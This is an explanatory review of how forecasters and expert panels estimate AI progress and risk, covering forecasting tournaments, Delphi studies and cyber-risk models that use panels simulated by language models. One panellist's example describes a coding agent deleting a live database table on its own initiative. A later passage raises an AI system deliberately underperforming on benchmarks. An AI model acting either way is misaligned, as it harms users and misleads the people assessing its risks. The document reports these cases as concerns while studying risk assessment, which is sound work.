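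The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Even if AI surpassed the best humans by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, a little more than double the recent rate, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The panel seems to expect obstacles outside the technology, which may be why its forecast is lower than an economist who expects machines to outperform people might predict. In explaining their forecasts, for example, many panellists doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term against tuberculosis, HIV and malaria where health systems are weak.

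### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Its companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

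Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, equivalent to moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. But there is only weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule.

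Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
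| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but here both groups had expected too little. The experts were less wrong, though by how much depends on the scoring rule. Treating the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question gives Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, which are both very poor and not very different. The difference is clearer in the logarithmic scores, 2.5 against 3.8, because logarithmic scoring gives more weight to the fact that the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely.

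Experts have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but their better record may owe as much to optimism about their own subject as to insight. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the median expert forecast $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

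LEAP has been running for a much shorter time, and its early results on AI are similar. For example, a model soon reached the score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected only by the end of 2030.

In wave 8, participants also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the longest software tasks that the best model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. That was above the public's median and just short of the other two, with more than seven months of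 the year left.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the measure would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. Together, the experts' two median forecasts imply an oddly abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours in the middle of 2030 means doubling only about once every three years. The published summary gives no reason for the slowdown, and perhaps no panellist predicted it, since the two medians may come from different people. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown.

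An event can also come close to resolving a question without meeting its terms. In wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, so panellists who had expected early intervention have so far gained nothing on the question, even though they were roughly right about what governments would do.

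The record on AI capabilities described here has six items, four from the tournament and two from LEAP, and one of the six has not formally closed. The items are also closely related, because the same advances in large language models raised scores in mathematics, general knowledge, reading and programming. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would miss on all of them. If *n* forecasting errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. For six items and a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, that comes to 1.3. The record is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on language models between 2022 and 2026, but very weak evidence about whether they will continue to do so.

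Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions does not help in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on 38 questions and compared the groups' forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With so few questions, many of them easy, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, which would hide a real connection if there were one. For now, there are no grounds for expecting that weighting the tournament's extinction forecasts by short-range accuracy would raise or lower the pooled number. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1%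 chance and the experts 9%.

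## Delphi panels on AI risks and governance

Muehlhauser proposed a Delphi study of AI timelines in 2015, but it does not seem to have taken place. The AGI dates people quote today come from surveys and forecasting panels, and none of the Delphi studies described below asked for a date. Researchers have used the method to ask how AI will change particular professions, which of its risks are most serious, and what governments should do about them. Events will never settle most of these questions, so a panel's value depends largely on what its members learn from each other and how well the organisers report disagreement.

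### What the panels have been about

In *The future of artificial intelligence*, Alon, Haidar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 Delphi studies on AI from 2014 to 2024. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing rapid technological change* that most Delphi studies on AI have dealt with a single sector, such as health care, education or manufacturing. For example, one panel forecast the role of AI in pathology in 2030, and another looked for uses of AI in car factories. Such results are hard to combine into a general picture of AI's future because the panels answered different questions.

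Ojanen and colleagues found very few Delphi studies about governing AI. The closest was *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and Hatzakis, 2023), which mapped the main ethical issues and possible remedies in general terms. Formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the remedies its panel supported least, whereas the panel that Ojanen and colleagues questioned about a year later wanted enforceable regulation and more citizen participation. The two studies asked different questions, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about saying "experts agree" on the basis of one panel.

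### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round Delphi from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. They emailed people in their own database, asked panellists to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and posted a public self-nomination form. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey, so the professional networks and public form seem to have supplied about 40% of the panel.

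The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America. Among those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% (nine people) worked at companies building the most advanced AI.

Panellists rated only those of the 24 risks they felt they knew enough about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. On average, panellists claimed knowledge of more than eight risks, which suggests that many overestimated their expertise. Because a different group rated each risk, one risk may score higher than another because it is more serious or because its raters tend to worry more.

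The panel estimated severity in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with the mean probability that each causes a catastrophe within five years.

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
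|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks means little. False information is one of the 18, but its interval extends below 10%.

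The effect of mitigations is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid steering the panel, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The largest reductions were in risks that started high, perhaps only because those had more room to fall.

Each panellist also chose up to three risks from the full list that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of panellists. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%. The panel's concerns were therefore spread widely across the risks, and they did not always match its severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th in severity.

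### What passed between the rounds

In the later rounds, panellists saw histograms beside a language model's summaries of the comments, and could also open the comments themselves. This gave dissenters a better chance to be heard than they had in the experiments where students saw only a median and quartiles.

For instance, the feedback summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals included the objection that AI has no goals of its own. One panellist quoted this objection and replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while working through a list of tasks it has set itself. They argued that whether the agent "really" has a goal makes no practical difference, because it has still done something its user did not want.

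Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the answers changed between rounds, so the published results do not show whether the panel converged. Others may be able to check this using the released data. The supplement suggests that panellists may have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings, since its example of feedback on vulnerability comes from the second and third rounds, but its example for severity comes only from the third.

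The panellists' comments show that some people changed their minds and others did not. One had thought the education sector barely vulnerable to problems caused by interacting AI systems, but changed their rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading other people's arguments. Another raised their ratings for competition between developers after deciding that it lay behind several severe scenarios. But a panellist who thought everyone highly vulnerable to false information wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The organisers selected three to five comments for each risk, partly for variety, so these examples don't show how common each reaction was.

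Unchanged answers are hard to interpret because the survey form, unusually, already contained each panellist's earlier answers and kept them unless the panellist changed them. This was a sensible way to save effort, since each risk required 38 numbers (five levels of severity in two scenarios, plus ratings for seven kinds of people or organisations and 14 sectors), and someone who rated eight risks had about 300 to consider. But an unchanged answer may come from someone who weighed the other side's case and rejected it, or from someone who skipped the page. In DeGroot's model, people who don't change their answers gain influence over the final result, and some panellists here may have left theirs unchanged because they were tired.

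Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. In the RAND study of 1963–64, only 8% of the science panel answered every questionnaire.

### What a 21.5% chance of catastrophe means

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is a mean. If all 120 raters answered, its 95% interval implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, there must have been many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones. In a hypothetical panel where 96 people say 8% and 24 say 75%, the mean and interval would be almost the same as the published ones, but the median would be 8%. The real answers were surely more varied, but 21.5% is probably well above what a typical panellist believed, and high answers from a worried minority probably account for much of it.

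The published distribution over the five levels of severity is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the panellists disagreed. An average probability of 20% for catastrophe could mean that every panellist gave it about 20%, or that a fifth of them gave it nearly 100% and the rest gave it almost none.

The definition of catastrophe also matters because it covers harms of unequal severity. Panellists could count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harms such as a "total surveillance state" or the collapse of democracy around the world. The organisers suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

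Some panellists thought AI had already passed the financial threshold. Comments on fraud and cyberattacks put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. The comments are anonymous and may all be from one person, but anyone who read the scale this way would have had good reason to answer close to 100%. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic on the scale even if society as a whole were flourishing. A third asked whether to count all the harm done by a biased medical system, or only the harm beyond what doctors would have done without it.

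A Delphi can correct misunderstandings like these because panellists reveal them in their comments. The organisers had caught one in a pilot test with six experts, and raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. Changing the scale was harder by the main study, because any change between rounds would have made the answers impossible to compare, as happened at RAND in the 1960s.

Forecasting tournaments give much lower estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they count only disasters that kill at least about 800 million people. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the experts' answers implied a chance of about 31% by 2035. Much of the gap between the Delphi and tournament estimates could therefore come from different definitions of catastrophe.

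Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since 2.2% and 21.5% would count as agreeing.

The choice of experts may have raised the figures too. People who spend their careers on a particular danger are likely to take it seriously, and those who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They wanted specialists because a generalist forecaster could not easily distinguish 24 technical risks. That is a reasonable basis for ranking the risks, but a weaker one for relying on the probabilities.

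The separate figures also cannot be combined to give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap. A hostile group that uses AI to build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, Peter Slattery, one of the organisers, describes competitive dynamics as a risk that creates other risks. If the panel had the same few disasters in mind each time, the overall chance could be little more than the highest single figure, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for an overall chance, and they warn against inferring one from their results.

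The project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less cautious than the paper. It gives the 18 risks as its first finding and adds that most established risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe "intolerable". The paper cites guidelines for this that are about dams, for which engineers have records of past failures. The paper itself uses 10% only as a convenient line for comparing the risks, and a small change in the scale could move some of them across it. Slattery told Burnham that the team was not saying these things would definitely happen, only that experts thought they deserved attention now.

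### When a panel counts as agreeing

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus criterion to the questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, which used five-point scales. The panel had reached consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, which leaves some doubt about the rule they used. They did not apply a consensus criterion to severity, because panellists had given distributions instead of single answers.

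A criterion like this can hide a few strong dissenters. Suppose 20 people rate how responsible AI companies are for a risk. Thirteen say 4, three say 3, two say 5 and two say 1, meaning the companies have no responsibility at all. This still counts as consensus, because 18 of the 20 are within a point of the median and 65% are on it.

Consensus was much more common at the top of the scale. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the criterion, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The organisers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. This may be true, but part of the difference follows from how medians work. If the median is 5 and the scale stops at 5, more than half of the answers must be 5, so the panel passes the 50% test and is close to passing the 60% one, whereas a median of 3 does not require half of the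 answers to be 3.

The panel saw AI users and the wider public as most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers, governments and regulators as most responsible. According to Saeri and colleagues, disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values, while disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts and could be reduced by better evidence.

Some of the disagreement was also about the meaning of "responsibility". One panellist rated regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, and argued that holding them responsible would be like blaming judges for crime. The survey had defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. A person who thinks that regulators have a duty to act but do not cause the harm has to choose a number in between, and readers cannot tell why they chose it. Separate questions about each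 component would have shown whether this panellist disagreed with the others.

The 24 risks included a minority concern, harm to AI systems themselves, in case some of them turn out to be able to suffer. The organisers moved its ratings from the main charts to the supplement because the severity scale did not cover such harm and panellists could not agree on how to interpret the question. They warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the issue is unimportant. One rater wrote that the risk was more than 99.999% likely to be nothing, but that in the remaining case the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude, a view that a five-point severity scale cannot record.

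Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for the disagreements their Delphi left unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023, but the two camps' forecasts had hardly moved after eight weeks, so there is limited reason to hope it would resolve these disagreements.

### Panels that look for disagreement

Murray Turoff proposed a different approach, the Policy Delphi, in 1970. Its organisers choose panellists who are likely to disagree, because they want to bring out the full range of options and the arguments for and against each. They do not expect a consensus, though one may emerge.

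A Policy Delphi typically asks separate questions about how desirable, feasible and important each option is. Suppose one panellist thinks an international treaty on AI would be excellent but will never happen, and another thinks it would be a disaster. Both might answer "no" if asked only whether governments should pursue one. Separate ratings show that only the first could change their mind if a treaty became politically realistic.

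Ojanen and colleagues used this method in 2024 to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 people from policymaking, academia, think tanks, campaign groups and industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 took part in both, so the panel had 29 members in all.

The panel often did not expect the outcomes it wanted. Of those who answered, 81% thought it likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 86% thought this undesirable. Strong international treaties or institutions for AI by 2030 were considered desirable by 86%, but likely by only 28%. The panel was similarly pessimistic about citizens being given a greater say. To keep the European Union's AI Act from becoming outdated, 84% thought it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the law. This scored above features of the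 law's design, such as a definition of AI that does not depend on any particular technology.

The study departs from a normal Delphi in several ways. In the second round, the organisers mentioned general findings from the first but did not show the panel detailed results or ask anyone to revise an answer. They also admitted new members and asked mostly new questions. They chose this design to collect as many views as possible, and it made the rounds more like two linked surveys. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone found an opponent's argument convincing.

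Ojanen and colleagues suggest that a Policy Delphi suits a fast-changing subject like AI better than a conventional Delphi does. That is plausible, but they did not run a conventional panel on the same questions, so their results don't test it.

Ojanen and colleagues also measured consensus differently from Saeri and colleagues. They added up the answers at two neighbouring points on a five-point scale, and called the total high consensus at about 80%, medium at 70% and low at 60%. For example, when asked whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons, 41% of the panel said "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, which Ojanen and colleagues report as high consensus. Under the rule that Saeri and colleagues give in their methods, the same answers would not count as consensus, because only 41% were on the median. With about 20 people in each round, a single answer can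 also change a result by roughly five percentage points, half the gap between consensus levels.

The written comments contained disagreements that the ratings did not show. Panel members gave similar ratings for the overall level of risk from AI, but they had different risks in mind. Some were thinking of near-term problems, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and others of threats to human survival. Citizen participation came last in the panel's ranking of priorities, though several members stressed its importance in their comments. An organiser who had published only the averages would have reported that the panel agreed about risk and was indifferent to citizen participation.

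A panel can also express only the disagreements that its members bring to it, and no method of analysis can recover the arguments of people who were not on it. In the second round, 80% rejected the idea that European policy should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. Only one of the 19 people who answered that round came from industry, and Ojanen and colleagues say this imbalance may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They published the percentage who chose each answer and quoted individual members, so readers can see that 10% supported self-regulation.

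### Analysing dissent

Organisers can look for patterns in disagreement after any Delphi, including one designed to reach consensus. Warth, von der Gracht and Darkow (2013) developed a systematic way to do this in *A dissent-based approach for multi-stakeholder scenario development*, a study of electric vehicles. They analyse outliers, answers that form two opposing clusters, differences between stakeholder groups, and the influence of what people want on what they expect.

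A median can hide opposing clusters of ratings. If ten people rate a risk out of 5, the median is 3 whether they all choose 3 or five choose 1 and five choose 5. A histogram shows the split, and the organisers can then ask what each group believes. If each has a coherent picture of the future, describing the two scenarios is more useful than reporting the median.

Comparing groups can help explain a split. If people who work for AI companies give low ratings and academics give high ones, the companies' staff may know more about the safeguards, or they may have an interest in appearing safe. The comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that the panel's average depends on how many of each group the organisers recruited. Saeri and colleagues had nine panellists from leading AI companies, divided among 24 risks, so their data could support only a very rough comparison.

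To test for wishful thinking, an organiser would need each panellist's ratings of both desirability and probability, to check whether people who find a policy more desirable also consider it more likely. The European panel as a whole considered the most desirable policies rather unlikely, but those who most wanted a treaty might still have given it better odds than the others did.

For a panel on AI risks, this kind of analysis could be more informative than another round. It would show whether the high catastrophe estimates came from one profession, from people who read the $100 billion threshold as $20 billion a year, or from people with a distinct argument. A decision-maker would want to respond differently to each.

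### Panels without rounds, and ratings of what AI can do now

Theodore Gordon, who had organised the RAND forecasts with Helmer, later worked with Adam Pease on a version of Delphi without rounds. In a real-time Delphi, which they described in 2006, participants log in to a website, give their answers and reasons, and immediately see the current averages and other people's comments. They can return and revise their answers as often as they like until the study closes. This removes the long gaps between questionnaires that Gordon and Helmer had regretted.

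The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, used a real-time Delphi to collect views on how the world should govern AGI. Participants rated proposed rules and institutions and could comment on them. Everyone who logs in later can read a dissenter's objection without waiting for an organiser to summarise it. But people who arrive late may see the group's average before they have formed a view. The organisers then lose the independent first answers that Dalkey found useful for judging how uncertain a group is.

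The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has asked experts about what AI can already do. In a study published in 2023, computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from the OECD's test of adult literacy and numeracy. They disagreed more about numeracy than literacy, partly because some imagined a system built specially for the test and others imagined a single system that could handle every kind of question. The OECD's 2025 capability indicators place AI on five-level scales in nine areas, such as language, creativity and social interaction. A single level for each area is easy to read, but it does not show how much the experts disagreed in choosing it. Experts who disagree about what a system can do today can often test it, which is not true of the Delphi panels' disagreements about catastrophe.

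## Expert estimates in AI risk models, and panels simulated by language models

When two experts give different probabilities of a catastrophe, the numbers don't show what they disagree about. One may expect AI to lead many more people to attempt an attack, while the other doubts that the attempts would succeed. A risk model separates these questions. Analysts split a route to harm into steps, ask experts about each step, and calculate the overall risk from the answers. This requires far more estimates than asking a single question, so some teams have begun to use language models in place of the experts.

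*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* takes the simpler approach. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising about fivefold to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These two figures don't show whether the experts expected more attempts or a higher success rate.

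### Building a risk model

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to divide such a question. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and have mostly applied their method to cybercrime.

They first choose a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists of each allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic and in which AI might help the attacker. They then break the scenario into parameters and multiply them:

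expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × damage per success

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities that the attacker gets through each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

The analysts next use crime statistics and past cases to estimate every parameter for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. A specialist reviews these baseline figures. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three deliberate errors.

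Each parameter also needs a capability indicator, a measurement that shows how much an AI system could help. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. For each of roughly five tasks, experts then estimate the parameter's value, assuming that this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve and that attackers have full access to the system. They follow the IDEA protocol, making one private estimate before a discussion and another after it.

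Analysts can use the experts' answers to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of risk, so they can assess a new AI system without consulting the experts again. The conversion is useful only while the benchmark can still distinguish between systems. Once the best systems solve every task, further progress no longer changes the score, although it may still change the risk.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer turns each expert's best guess and range for each parameter into a probability distribution. It then repeats the following many times: it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values.

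The simulation therefore produces a linear pool of the experts' totals, which avoids the discrepancy from pooling each step separately. An expert whose estimates are all unusually high keeps an equal share of the final distribution, and readers can see that share if the analysts publish the whole distribution, not just its mean.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the scenario. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and more likely to match a benchmark. But a detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same step, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack. Someone who works on such models says, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

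### How small errors compound

Suppose an attack has four stages, each with a true success probability of 50%. The attack succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. An expert who estimates 60% for every stage gets 13% overall, about twice the true figure, and one who estimates 40% gets 2.6%. Each expert is off by only ten percentage points per stage, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of five.

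The overall error is smaller if the individual errors are unrelated, because some of them cancel out. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, four unrelated errors typically combine to a factor of about 1.2² = 1.44, while four errors in the same direction combine to 1.2⁴ = 2.07. Splitting a question into steps therefore works best when the estimates do not share a bias.

Experts also have to estimate the probability of passing each stage given success at the earlier ones. If half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of four stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time, the average attacker has a 50% chance at any stage considered alone. This again suggests an overall figure of 6.25%. But those who pass the first stage are mostly skilled, so their chance at the second is 82%, and the chance is higher still at later stages. The true overall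 figure is 33%. An expert who forgot the condition would underestimate the risk by a factor of five, even if they judged the attackers' skill correctly.

The method handles this by asking for conditional probabilities, but it leaves out some other links. For example, Murray and colleagues do not connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. The LessWrong commenter replies that modelling such links would require estimates of more parameters, which might be no better than ignoring the links. The method also captures uncertainty about average damage rather than the full range of possible attacks, so it probably understates the total if a few enormous attacks cause most of the harm.

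If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores will be too low and the risk model will underestimate how much the system helps at every step. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error would matter more than any other parameter if they included it in the model.

### Seven experts and a hacking benchmark

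An earlier pilot from the same team tested the elicitation on a single stage. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help of AI systems of different abilities. Professional forecasters estimated the baseline without AI at 25%.

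The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that uses the fastest human team's solve time as a measure of each task's difficulty. The organisers chose five tasks, with solve times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

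The organisers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and nine attended. Two left after the first hour, and the organisers removed the answers of two others who had misread the question. The published answers therefore come from seven people on the first two tasks and five on the last three. They worked in two groups that did not hear each other's discussions. The table shows the mean estimate in each group, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix.

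| Hardest task the AI can solve | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

On the first task, discussion seems to have cleared up a misunderstanding, since one Group B member's estimate dropped from 75% to 30%. On the fourth, discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the group means grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A's answers went from 40–60% to 55–60%, and the two remaining members of Group B both settled on 33%.

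The groups adopted different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real operations, which involve many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about how realistic a task was and less about how hard.

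If the organisers had run only one group, they would have found close agreement on the hardest task, at either 72% or 38%. The mean of all five answers is 58%, but no answer was between 38% and 70%. With so few people, chance could explain much of the difference between the groups. Still, the result shows that agreement within a panel can depend on which argument its members happen to hear. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

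Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help, since the experts disagreed about what solving them means for real crime. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### Nine scenarios and one human panel

The team then built complete models of nine types of cyberattack, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario alone required 50 best guesses from each expert in each round, with ranges and reasons.

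For the other eight of the nine scenarios, the team used simulated experts to estimate AI's effect. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of a cybersecurity professional and asked it to estimate each parameter in each role. They used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the answers. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

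On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates together makes these gaps much larger. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 50% lower, the total damage is one-eighth as large. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

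The human panel's total also had a longer tail of high estimates than the simulated panel's, because the simulated experts agreed more closely. A minority of high values pulled the human panel's mean total above the range covering the middle half of its distribution. A decision-maker who saw only the simulated result would have missed the possibility of very large losses that some human answers implied.

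Both panels made obvious mistakes. One human expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, which implies that AI would hinder the attackers. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored the report on the nine scenarios. Their panels usually consist of five copies of one language model with different personas, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate and a written reason. Another language model mediates by summarising the statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, without saying who held which view. The simulated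 experts then revise their answers.

Nobody knows the true value of most parameters in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for related questions with known answers. They took published results on how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The table shows the average error in percentage points for panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. The last column shows the error from using the average of the remaining results as the estimate.

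| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels' success does not seem to come from the models remembering the results. When the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench results without any context, they were off by 13 to 19 points. But the panels' stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

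A reliable estimator should also do worse when it has less evidence. The correlation between estimates and results was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym when the names of the AI systems and benchmarks were hidden. Negative values are unsurprising, because leaving out a strong system's result lowers the average of the remaining results, and a panel with no other information will guess near that average. With full information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Almost all the improvement came from revealing the systems' names.

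These tests support only the claim that the panels can place a known AI system among similar ones, which is much easier than predicting how criminals would use an AI system that does not exist yet. The panels answered only once in these tests, so the results don't show that the Delphi rounds made them more accurate.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points and Opus 4.1's panel by 12.8, mostly because Opus 4.1's estimates were higher. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points. In the ransomware scenario, both simulated panels gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they disagreed about quantities. The next table shows the median final answers for an AI system that could solve the hardest task.

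| | No AI | Human | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
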